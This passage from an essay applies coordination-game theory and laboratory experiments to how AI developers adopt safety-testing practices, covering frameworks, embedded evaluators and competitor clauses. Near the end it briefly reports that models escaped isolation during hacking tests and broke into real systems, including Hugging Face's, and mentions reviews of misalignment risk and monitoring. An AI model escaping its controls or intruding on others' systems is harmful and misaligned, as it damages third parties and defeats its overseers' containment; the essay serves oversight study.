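Some evidence suggests that people put too much weight on outstanding results. Weidenholzer cites decision-making experiments in which high recent payoffs attracted people even to options with a low expected return. Khan compares copying the best to choosing a career in acting or sport, where a few visible stars make the profession look attractive although most who try it earn little. Company managers have more time and better advice than most people in experiments, but they must judge from a few competitors over a short period.

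Developers that copy the most successful, like those that play a best reply, don't count harm to outsiders unless someone makes them pay for it. If the public bore the whole loss from the accident, the light tester would earn 100 in every period, and even a developer that could see every company's accounts before copying would choose light testing.

How a developer pays for accidents also affects whether others copy it. In the first example, an accident lowers the light tester's earnings by 200 in one period out of ten, for an expected cost of 20 per period. If the developer pays through lawsuits after the accident, competitors see it earning 100 in most periods and may copy it. If it must instead pay a premium of 20 every period for insurance that covers the accident, it earns a steady 80. The expected cost is the same, but competitors can see in any period that light testing earns less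 than 90.

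## What people do in laboratory coordination games

The theory shows what happens if players choose best replies or copy the most successful, but not which rule real people follow. To find out, economists have paid volunteers to play coordination games in the laboratory, where the experimenter sets the payoffs and decides who plays whom. In all the coordination experiments described here, A is the risk-dominant choice and B is the efficient one, as in the running game.

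### Circles and closed groups

Keser, Ehrhart and Berninghaus (1998), in *Coordination and local interaction*, gave every player two partners. Some played in closed groups of three, and others played in circles of eight with the person on either side. They played 20 rounds with the payoffs of the running game, except that a player earned the *lower* of the payoffs from the two partners instead of the average. Seven of the eight closed groups soon settled on B, while all eight circles moved to A. Berninghaus and colleagues, who include these sessions in their larger study, add that convergence was slow in some circles and that in only four of the eight was every player choosing A when play stopped.

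This looks like good support for Ellison's prediction that local interaction leads quickly to the risk-dominant practice. But the same researchers then repeated the comparison with average payoffs, as in the running game. They also added larger circles and a lattice, which is a square grid whose opposite edges join up. Each treatment had eight separate populations of students at the University of Karlsruhe.

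| Who deals with whom | Payoff from partners | Players | A-choices, round 1 | A-choices, all 20 rounds | Populations that reached all-A | Populations that reached all-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed group, two partners | Lower | 3 | 29% | 15% | 2 | 7 |
| Circle, two partners | Lower | 8 | 47% | 75% | 8 | 1 |
| Closed group, two partners | Average | 3 | 25% | 12% | 1 | 8 |
| Circle, two partners | Average | 8 | 31% | 28% | 2 | 5 |
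| Circle, four partners | Average | 16 | 47% | 34% | 1 | 4 |
| Lattice, four partners | Average | 16 | 51% | 61% | 5 | 1 |

(A population that reached both conventions at different times counts in both columns.)

The prediction failed on the circle with two partners and average payoffs, which is the running game on Ellison's simplest network. Five of the eight circles reached all-B, and four of those stayed there. If players had strictly best-replied, two adjacent A-players would have converted a circle of eight to A in three rounds, and no circle could have moved into all-B while anyone still used A. Yet the circles that reached all-B took more than four rounds on average to get there. Players in circles still chose A more often than players in closed groups, but with average payoffs the difference was not statistically significant.

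Counting the average payoff instead of the lower one should not have changed what best-repliers chose, because with two partners, A is the best reply under both rules as soon as one partner uses it. The change does reduce the loss from choosing B. A player with one partner using A and one using B loses 50 points by choosing B when the lower payoff counts (10 instead of 60), but only 20 when the average counts (50 instead of 70). The players evidently responded to the size of the loss, which best-repliers would ignore, since A's share fell from 75% to 28%.

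### The player on the border

Ellison's argument depends on players with one A-partner and one B-partner switching to A, because A cannot otherwise spread around a circle. Berninghaus and colleagues found that, in the average-payoff circle, players in that position chose A in the next round 47% of the time, although A was always the best reply. Best reply predicted choices much better when both partners had used the same practice. Players chose A 4% of the time after two B-partners and 89% of the time after two A-partners.

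Players may learn to choose best replies with practice. Those on the border chose A 40% of the time in the first ten rounds and 60% in the last ten, and Berninghaus and colleagues conclude that behaviour converges to best reply. But part of this rise could be due to a change in which circles still had borders. Circles that settled on B no longer had border players, so the later figures come mostly from circles where B was already doing badly.

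People also tended to repeat their own last choice. Among border players, 19.6% of those who had just used B switched to A, and 17.9% of those who had just used A switched to B. These rates nearly cancel, so a border between a block of A-players and a block of B-players would move fewer than two places in a hundred rounds. With best-repliers, it would move one place every round. When only the lower payoff counted, 34.5% switched from B to A and 13.3% from A to B, enough to move the border one place about every five rounds. That difference explains much of why A took over one kind of circle and not the other. However, the rates are averages over different people, and some of the apparent inertia may come from individuals who preferred one option throughout.

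A is the best reply when at least two of a player's four partners play A. Players with exactly two such partners chose A only 53% of the time on the circle and 58% on the lattice. With one such partner the figures were 9% and 21%, and with three, 88% and 80%. The players behaved as if the tipping point were near one half, as it would be if they were following the majority. A population that follows the majority has no built-in tendency to move towards the risk-dominant practice.

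In the laboratory, A did significantly better on the lattice than on the circle, although Morris's contagion thresholds imply that it spreads more easily round a circle when players have four neighbours each in both networks. The players had identical instructions and did not know how they were arranged. Berninghaus and colleagues think instability is the reason. A player's neighbours on the lattice are not neighbours of each other, so they face different surroundings and are less likely to settle on the same choice. Players changed their choices in 14.1% of decisions on the lattice and 10.9% on the circle, and those who had seen more changes around them were more likely to choose A. A million simulated sessions for each network, all with the same decision rule, also produced more changes on the lattice. If developers react in the same way, partners who keep revising their testing policies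 could push a company towards light testing even if most of them are using demanding tests at the time.

### How bad a bet is B?

Boun My, Willinger and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Structure d’interactions et problème de coordination*, varied the payoffs as well as the network. They put 192 students in Strasbourg into groups of eight for 50 periods. In half the groups, each player played a partner from the whole group in each period. In the other half, the players sat in a circle and each played one of their two neighbours. Three payoff tables gave critical shares of about 0.45, 0.33 and 0.20, so B was a slightly worse bet than A in the first table and a much worse one in the last. The running game has a critical share of 0.3, between those of the second and third tables.

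| Critical share q* | Anyone may meet anyone: final state of four groups | Circle: final state of four groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 4 at B | 4 at B |
| 0.33 | 3 at B, 1 at A | 2 at B, 2 at A |
| 0.20 | 2 at B, 2 at A | 3 at A, 1 evenly split |

(A group counts as being at a practice if at least seven of its eight players used it in the last period.)

Ellison's model predicts that everyone on each of these circles will end up playing A, because under all three payoff tables A is a player's best reply if even one of their two neighbours plays it. In the laboratory, the outcome depended heavily on the payoffs. All-B made up a significantly larger proportion of the coordinated periods when the critical share was 0.45 than when it was 0.20.

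An earlier version, *Global versus local interaction in coordination games*, describes a sharp contrast with the result of Keser and colleagues. The rule that counted only the lower payoff probably explains much of the contrast, since a single partner choosing A sharply reduced the payoff from B. Boun My and colleagues found no significant overall difference between circles and groups where anyone could meet anyone. But with only four groups for each combination of network and payoffs, a difference had to separate nearly all the groups to be significant. The table tends to show more A on the circle at the two lower critical shares, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect of local interaction.

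Groups on a circle also settled no faster than groups in which anyone could meet anyone. Boun My and colleagues treated a group as settled once at least seven of its eight players used the same practice in every remaining period. On average, groups settled around period 20 when anyone could meet anyone and around period 33 on the circle, counting the one circle that never settled as 51. The difference was not significant, but its direction is the opposite of what the theory predicts. The experiment is a weak test of Ellison's claim about speed, because the long waits he predicts without a circle arise in large populations. In a group of eight where anyone can meet anyone, two to five simultaneous mistakes, depending on the payoffs, are enough to move the group from B to A.

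How a group began mattered a great deal. Counting the groups by the number of players who chose B in the first period gives this pattern:

| B-players in period 1, out of 8 | Groups | At B in period 50 | At A in period 50 | Evenly split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 or 8 | 14 | 12 | 1 | 1 |

No group that started with five or fewer B-players recovered. Most of the students started with B, as volunteers in coordination experiments usually do, so these sessions tested whether an efficient practice could survive. They provide little evidence about whether it could replace an established practice of light testing, which is the situation developers face if most of them now test lightly.

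### Patience as an alternative to best reply

Players in Strasbourg chose the best reply to the previous period's choices 86% of the time when anyone could meet anyone and 81% of the time on the circle. Boun My and colleagues suggest that circle players were looking ahead. A player with only two neighbours may keep choosing B for a few periods to persuade them to do the same, which would be much harder with seven possible partners. This explanation would account for two circles in which a lone A-player switched and everyone ended up choosing B, but the experiment did not test it directly.

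The payoffs of the running game show why such patience might protect demanding testing but not introduce it. Suppose one of a demanding developer's two partners lapses. The developer then earns 20 points less per period by sticking with B than by switching to A. If two periods of patience bring the partner back, the developer has given up 40 points, which it makes up in four periods by earning 90 at all-B instead of 80 at all-A. A developer that tries to set an example when everyone else tests lightly gives up 70 points per period. Even if two periods converted everyone, it would need another 14 to make up the loss.

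Best-replying developers would ignore this calculation. Real companies plan ahead, so the model probably exaggerates how readily a developer abandons demanding tests after one partner's lapse. It may be more accurate for a developer surrounded by light testers, since even a patient company has little reason to adopt demanding tests first unless it expects others to follow quickly.

### Less regular networks

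Real business relationships don't form circles or grids. In Cassar's (2007) *Coordination and cooperation in local, random and small world networks*, players tended towards B in all three types of network, and chose it significantly more often in small-world networks.

Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues (2013), in *Coordination on Networks*, doubt that last result. They point out that Cassar had only ten runs of the coordination game, with 18 players each, and that the differences between networks were small. Their own experiment used a game with the same incentives as Cassar's and a critical share of one third. In each of four sessions, 20 students played four rounds of 30 periods on networks where everyone had five partners. Two of the four networks were random. The other two consisted of four groups of five, in which each member was linked to everyone else in the group and to one person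 outside it. These groups have the same structure as the group of five demanding testers that can hold out against light neighbours in the running game.

In simulations where 85% of best-repliers started at B, matching the students' average, the random network ended up with about 31 percentage points fewer B-players than the clustered one. When simulated players had a 10% chance of error, every population went to all-A on both networks. By contrast, most of the students soon chose B, and the share who did so was no different on the two networks.

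The clusters still had some influence. In two of the eight clustered networks, at least one group settled on A while another settled on B, as the theory of cohesive groups allows. In four others, every group settled on B, and in the remaining two, some groups settled on B while others kept changing. Overall, three-quarters of the groups of five ended with every member choosing B.

Antonioni and colleagues also estimated how players responded to their partners. A player who always made the best reply would choose B only when more than two-thirds of their partners did. The students became more likely to choose B as more partners did, but crossing the two-thirds mark raised the probability by less than ten percentage points. Simulations that used this gradual response instead of best reply reproduced the lack of difference between networks. This shows that a modest change in individual behaviour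 is enough to remove a large predicted effect of the network.

Experience also seems to help groups reach B. In *Equilibrium selection in network coordination games*, Frey, Corten and Buskens (2013) found that experienced players coordinated on the efficient outcome even though it was riskier. Inexperienced groups adjusted to one another gradually, and the shape of the network did not affect their chance of reaching B. As Antonioni and colleagues note, the networks had only six members, so their shapes could not differ much. But six companies promised the White House that they would hire auditors, so the small size makes the result more relevant to the leading developers.

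### How people respond to lapses

Ellison's long-run result requires players to make mistakes and their neighbours to respond by switching. Frey and colleagues examined how players reacted when somebody departed from an established convention, and they report that the reactions challenge the idea that such noise favours the risk-dominant outcome. The border rates in Karlsruhe also count against this idea, because a B-player whose partner had just switched to A usually stayed with B.

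Mäs and Helbing, in *Random Deviations Improve Micro–Macro Predictions*, ran two experiments in which a simple rule without errors fitted 96% of decisions but failed to predict what the groups did as a whole. Adding random deviations to the rule improved the predictions considerably, because even a few deviations can set off a cascade. This supports the general approach of models like Ellison's, in which rare mistakes decide the outcome, but it does not show that mistakes push a population towards A, since that depends on how other players react to them.

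### Could anyone copy the best?

Most players in these experiments could not have been copying high earners, even though B often succeeded. In Karlsruhe, players learned how many of their partners had chosen each option, but not what anyone else earned. Antonioni and colleagues gave their students the same kind of information, and say that it rules out imitation based on payoffs. In Strasbourg, players saw what their current partner earned, but copying a partner who earned more could only have helped A, because the A-player in a mixed pair always earns more. Copy-the-best favours B when players can see the earnings of a B-player whose partners also play B.

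The experiment by Frey and colleagues came closest to providing that information. According to Antonioni and colleagues, participants in most runs knew everyone's choices and positions, from which they could have worked out everyone's payoffs. But players who understood the game might have chosen B for its higher joint payoff without looking for a successful player to copy.

A direct test would keep Ellison's circle and the payoffs of the running game and change only how far away players can see others' earnings. If players copy whoever earns the most, they should settle on A when they see earnings one place away and on B when they see earnings two places away. If they choose best replies, the extra information should make no difference. None of the experiments described here makes that comparison, so B's good results in the laboratory are evidence against strict best reply but not evidence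 for copy-the-best.

### A race between two companies

Fernández Domingos and Han ran an experiment closer to AI development. Participants recruited online each played a company racing one competitor to develop a technology. In every round, they chose either SAFE, which moved them one step forward, or UNSAFE, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more in that round whatever the competitor did. After at least five rounds, the race had a 20% chance of ending each round. Whoever was ahead when it ended won 100 points, worth £2.

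UNSAFE choices carried a private risk. A winner who had chosen UNSAFE throughout had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing all its earnings from the race, depending on the treatment, and one who had done so half the time faced half that risk. Losers faced no such risk, and nobody's choices could harm anyone outside the race.

The researchers preregistered the predictions that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% instead of 60%, and that their general taste for risk, measured with a choice among gambles, would affect their play. The data supported neither prediction. In the main analysis, which covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants from the second round onwards, 56% of choices were unsafe at each level of risk.

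At a maximum risk of 10%, the unsafe share was 64%. In a simple comparison, this was significantly higher than in the other treatments. But the researchers added this treatment and recruited its participants after seeing the earlier results. South Africans made up 69% of these participants, compared with 23% in the 60% treatment and 43% in the 90% treatment. When the analysis controls for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between treatments are no longer significant. The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that greater private danger makes people more careful.

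Fernández Domingos and Han then ran an exploratory search for other patterns, which carries less weight than a registered test. The clearest pattern was that participants tended to follow their competitor. The odds that a participant would choose UNSAFE were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high if the competitor had just done so, depending on the statistical model. Some of this may reflect lasting differences between pairs. In the registered type of model, which allows each pair its own general level of unsafe play, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the effect narrowly missed statistical significance.

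The experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development* does not establish the claim in the paper's title, though fear of being left behind may well drive some developers. When both players had just chosen SAFE, the one further behind was more likely to choose UNSAFE next, but this effect was significant in only one version of the analysis, and only narrowly (p = 0.048). After a player had chosen UNSAFE against a SAFE competitor, the estimate was reversed, with players further ahead more likely to choose UNSAFE again. A simpler version that ignored the players' recent choices when estimating the effect of position also linked being ahead with slightly more unsafe play, though not significantly.

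The results also don't show which rule spreads a testing practice. UNSAFE always paid more within a round, so a player who considered only that round would have chosen it every time, yet about 42% of the decisions were SAFE. Participants could see both their competitor's choices and earnings, and when one player chose UNSAFE and the other SAFE, the UNSAFE player always earned more that round. Someone who copied a competitor's choice because it earned more would therefore often have acted the same way as someone who answered one unsafe move with another.

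### From students to companies

Laboratory experiments have a large advantage over evidence from the industry because the experimenter knows the payoffs. A Karlsruhe student who stuck with B beside an A-partner was certainly not choosing the best reply to the previous round. If a company in the same position kept up demanding tests, an outsider could not tell whether it was departing from best reply or had customers who paid well for the tests. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people do not automatically follow Ellison's rule, even in a simple game they understand.

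These experiments are much poorer evidence about how often companies would depart from best reply. In Karlsruhe, a whole session with everyone choosing B earned 18 German marks, and one with everyone choosing A earned 16. A border player who chose B instead of A gave up a fifth of a mark. It is easy to be patient or hopeful when the loss is that small, but it may be harder for a company whose release is months late. The students in Antonioni and colleagues' experiment also took about two seconds per decision, while a company can have staff work out the consequences of a testing policy over several years. More careful thought might bring companies closer to best reply, or it might make them more willing to accept a loss now to change what their partners do later.

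The volunteers also had to coordinate without talking to each other. Berninghaus and colleagues cite experiments by Cooper and colleagues in which some kinds of communication before play helped people reach the efficient outcome. They also cite their own earlier finding that groups who expected to play more rounds were more likely to reach it. Both conditions favour demanding testing among a few large developers that can negotiate and expect to deal with each other for years. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil found that, when everyone interacted with everyone, small groups coordinated on the best outcome and large groups on the least risky one. The large-group result is less encouraging for agreements meant to cover the whole industry.

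The strong effect of payoffs in the Strasbourg experiment may be its most useful result for policy. In the theory, only a penalty of more than 20 points on light testing changes the running game's long-run convention on a circle. A penalty of 15 would give the running game a critical share of 0.45, and all four Strasbourg circles with that share ended at B. A penalty smaller than the theory requires might therefore be enough to keep demanding testing in place. But those circles started with at least seven of their eight players at B, so the experiment gives no reason to think that the same penalty would move an industry that starts with light tests.

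## How testing practices have spread among leading developers

In the industry, nobody sets the payoffs, and the evidence is mostly documents with known dates: company policies, announcements, evaluators' accounts of their contracts, and press reports. These show fairly well who adopted which practice and when, but much less about why.

### Who adopted what, and when

The oldest shared practice is the published safety framework, in which a developer names the abilities that would make a model dangerous and commits to safeguards against them. Anthropic released the first one in September 2023, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre for AI governance. Anthropic (2026) says in its running record of the policy that it meant to offer an example for other companies to draw on. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Meta, Microsoft,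 Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI published theirs in February 2025, though xAI's was a draft.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish such frameworks in time for the next summit, which met in Paris in February 2025. That deadline is a simpler explanation for the four February 2025 dates than copying between neighbours, although the dates as a whole look like a practice spreading that way.

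Outside testing before release began around early 2023, when the evaluation group METR, then part of another organisation, examined early versions of both OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. These two companies therefore shared an evaluator from the start. For years, outside testing usually remained limited. Apollo Research, another evaluation group, writes in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Tests at that stage come too late to catch a model that misbehaves during training or while the company's own staff are using it.

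In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house tests for deception and other misbehaviour on models the other had already released, and both published the results in August. The exercise required both companies to agree, so it was not a case of one copying the other.

Within about thirty hours, five company heads publicly supported embedded evaluators, who have employee-like access. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting them. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), links to posts in favour by Amodei, Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Based on the posting times encoded in the links, Musk posted one hour after Amodei, Altman two and a half hours after, Hassabis nine hours after and Nadella the next day.

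An essay by Hassabis in July 2026 prompted Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to discuss a standards body, according to CNN reporting that Rubio-Licht (2026) summarises in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* also reports that the talks preceded Amodei's public call. The companies have tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and modelled it on the one through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that it would set standards for pre-release testing and incident reporting, and certify outside auditors. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. How the body would enforce its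 standards remains open.

| Practice | Date | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Published framework with danger thresholds | September 2023 | Anthropic |
| | December 2023 | OpenAI |
| | May 2024 | Google DeepMind |
| | February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI (draft) |
| Testing each other's released models | Summer 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Public support for embedded evaluators | 12–13 September 2026 | Heads of Anthropic, SpaceX, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft |
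| Embedded evaluators under agreed terms | October 2026 | Anthropic |
| | November 2026 | OpenAI |
| Promise to hire an external auditor by 31 December | December 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX |
| Joint standards body (planned) | Around the turn of the year | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic |

The last promise sets deadlines for commitments the six companies made in September, when they signed an accord with the White House. Stan reports that by 31 December each company is also due to form an internal team to monitor model safety and to announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due a month later.

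### From announcement to practice

The practice a company announces can differ a good deal from the one it follows, as METR's work at Anthropic illustrates. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. Five days later METR published a review of the section of Anthropic's August risk report on the danger that the company's models might work against human intentions. This review did not result from the new access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they had agreed to the work before the announcement and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication but did neither, and METR's conclusions stayed the same.

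Even this light review gave the public information that was missing from Anthropic's published report. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They judged the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

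METR's next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), comes closer to the demanding practice. Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data along with the private version of the report. Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but also thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

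Preparing material for outsiders can help a developer find its own mistakes. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems, and found three. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company discovered only while assembling material for METR that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident.

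OpenAI's programme is more restricted than the one Altman promised. On 12 September, he pledged employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. A team of six from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access" (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site project.

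NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the assessors can read the staff's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need access to people above all, which is why these limits matter.

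The terms that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* give Apollo some protection against having its findings suppressed. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but cannot object to a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it falls short of Altman's pledge. To him, Goodfire's part looks like contract work because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

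More than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum letter. It calls for evaluators to have access equal to that of the company's own highly privileged staff, private conversations with relevant employees, and no other significant business with the company. OpenAI's pilot does not meet the conditions on access and conversation. Anthropic's choice of Accenture as an evaluator also fits the letter poorly. On the day the letter appeared, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the consulting firm would evaluate its models and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture makes money by helping clients deploy AI, so it has more to lose from an unfavourable finding than a non-profit evaluator does.

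Anthropic and OpenAI are the clearest cases of developers that have gone from endorsing embedded evaluators to letting them in. Both note that there is no standard yet for what these evaluators should see. The demanding practice (B) therefore still lacks the common protocol that is supposed to make it worth adopting.

### Best reply in writing

Some developers have written down how they would respond to a careless rival. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, stated that "we may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

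This clause is close to best reply, because OpenAI's response depends on the rival's conduct and not on its profits. But the clause only permits a change and limits its size, whereas a best-replier in the running game would switch fully to light testing (A).

Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, effective 8 July) contains three commitments that depend on competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as models that could replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost or that dramatically speed up AI progress.

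| What Anthropic finds | What it commits to |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and no competitor is close | Make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while its lead lasts |
| All competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make a strong case for safety | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay as needed |
| One competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make "a significant effort to meet or exceed" it, without necessarily delaying |

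The second commitment is also a form of best reply, but here Anthropic promises to be careful if the others are. The promise requires strong evidence about all the relevant competitors. One light tester among them would be enough to release Anthropic from its commitment and to allow an adjustment under OpenAI's clause. If six developers followed such rules exactly, one lapse could undo a demanding convention that takes two lapses to undo in the running game. However, neither company has to loosen anything, and Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too.

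Ellison's model has no counterpart to Anthropic's promise to be most careful when it is in the lead and nobody is close behind. That promise fits the models of AI races better, because a developer with a secure lead can slow down without losing the race.

### Did one company's loosening lead to another's?

In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its policy, which had committed it to stop training a model past a certain threshold unless it could be confident the model was safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The change came ten months after OpenAI published its clause about rivals, so it might look like a reply.

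The documents don't support that reading very well. Anthropic had reserved a similar right first, in a footnote to its October 2024 policy that allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. The current policy attributes the February change to a collective action problem, in which the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, but adds that "this situation has not yet arisen". Anthropic loosened its commitments because of what it expected competitors to do. The players in Ellison's model respond only to what their neighbours have already done, so they would not have changed course yet.

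Developers also loosen their rules for reasons unrelated to rivals. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval between its full evaluations from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had forced its staff to put frequency ahead of quality. It had just missed the old deadline by three days. When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause about rivals and of a move away from mandatory tests for disinformation. A chronological list of loosened commitments would therefore mix responses to rivals with routine revisions and changes that were merely convenient for the company.

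GovAI worried that other developers would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. In the months up to December 2026, OpenAI moved mostly in the other direction. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, it called for structured safety documentation before any leading developer continues a large reinforcement learning run. It has also promised to announce any use of its clause, and no such announcement is known. So the written rules allow developers to weaken their commitments as best replies to one another, but the public record contains no clear case of this.

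### Signs of copying

Anthropic's promise to match a competitor's better safeguard is the nearest thing to a written rule of imitation. Anthropic would copy whoever reduces risk the most with a burden it can bear, whereas a player who copies the best would copy whoever earns the most. A company following Anthropic's rule would never adopt light testing just because a more profitable rival used it. It would also never adopt a safeguard that was much more burdensome for it than for the rival.

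The five endorsements of September 2026 are the most striking apparent case of copying. Mowshowitz describes Altman's pledge as a response to Anthropic's, but neither rule from the theory explains a response within hours. Developers could not have been copying a successful neighbour, because nobody could have known by then whether embedded evaluators had made Anthropic more successful. Best reply doesn't explain it either, because one demanding developer among five partners is far too few to make B worthwhile in the running example.

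Publicly endorsing a practice takes much less effort than adopting it, though, and a company may be embarrassed to stay silent after a rival's promise. The companies had also been discussing outside testing for weeks. Either could explain the speed without anybody having compared earnings. None of the policies and announcements described here cites a competitor's revenue as a reason for adopting a test.

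On 30 November, OpenAI argued that a developer holding back alone can lose ground to competitors and proposed that all developers accept shared limits, according to the summary in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI's earlier *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for collective action among developers and government measures that shift their incentives. The company also backs the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives that would make embedded evaluators compulsory, Rubio-Licht reports. A company that thinks demanding tests are worthwhile only when others use them has good reason to want such a law. So does a company that would gain from testing lightly while others were careful, as long as it prefers everyone being careful to everyone being careless. Support for the bill therefore doesn't show whether testing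 is a coordination game or a prisoner's dilemma.

### Why similar timing proves little

Companies often change their practices at the same time because the same events affect all of them. Several such events occurred in 2026. During an internal hacking test, OpenAI's models escaped the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed its own break-ins between July and September. NPR notes that Altman made his promise after details of the Hugging Face attack had shaken the field and after Anthropic had announced its programme, so he could have been reacting to either.

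The White House accord makes the causes even harder to separate. Anthropic cites both its own pledge and the accord to explain its work with METR. OpenAI says its pilot fulfills the accord, and Mowshowitz complains that it doesn't mention Altman's earlier, stronger promise. Comparing the companies that signed the accord with those whose heads endorsed embedded evaluators helps a little. Meta and Nvidia promised to hire auditors, but their heads were not among the five who gave that endorsement, so the government probably influenced them more than Amodei's example did. Nadella endorsed embedded evaluators, but Microsoft is not among the six companies that signed the accord.

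Companies can also resemble each other because they learn from the same people. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI credits METR with introducing the idea of responsible scaling policies. Anthropic was the first company to publish one. If both took the idea from METR, their frameworks could look alike without either having copied the other. METR now evaluates models at both companies. It has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes this disclosure to argue that METR isn't independent. Practices can also spread between developers without any announcement, through a shared centre like this one or through staff who change employers.

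A shared evaluator can spread faults as well as good ideas. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by one outside partner, where a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet. Any other developer using tests with the same fault could have had a similar accident in the same months. Both developers might then have tightened their testing without knowing about each other.

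### The reflection problem

The economist Charles Manski described the general difficulty, which he called the **reflection problem**, in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993). Members of a group may behave alike because each responds to the others' behaviour, because each responds to the others' characteristics (such as size or wealth), or because all face the same circumstances. Manski showed that a researcher who knows only how individuals behave and how their group behaves on average often can't tell these explanations apart. Similarly, someone who sees a person and a mirror image move together can't tell which one moves the other without knowing something about mirrors.

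A small calculation shows the problem. Suppose a score from 0 to 100 measures how demanding each of six developers' tests are, and an accident affects them all. Each developer's score rises by

rise = d + b × (average rise among the other five)

where *d* is its direct response to the accident and *b* is how strongly it follows the others.

| Case | Direct response d | Following b | Rise at every developer |
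|---|---|---|---|
| Developers ignore each other | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Developers follow each other | 10 | 0.5 | 20 |

In the second case, the rise *r* satisfies *r* = 10 + 0.5*r*, so it is 20 points. An outsider sees six developers rise by 20 points in both cases, but imitation accounts for half of the rise in the second case and none of it in the first.

A researcher could tell the two cases apart by studying a cause that affects only one developer. Suppose one company has an accident that nobody else treats as a warning, and it directly responds with a 10-point increase. If developers ignore each other, the other five don't change. If they follow each other with *b* = 0.5, the company ends up 10.9 points higher and the others rise by 1.8 points each. Even in this ideal case, the researcher would have to detect a change of less than two points at five companies that all revise their policies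 several times a year for other reasons.

The order of announcements is weak evidence that one company copied another. If Altman posts after Amodei, Amodei's post may have caused Altman's, but if the two had been negotiating, they could have made similar statements in either order. Better evidence would be when each company made its decision, which announcements don't reveal.

### Data that would separate the causes

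Each explanation predicts something that the others do not, but most of the evidence needed to test them is private.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
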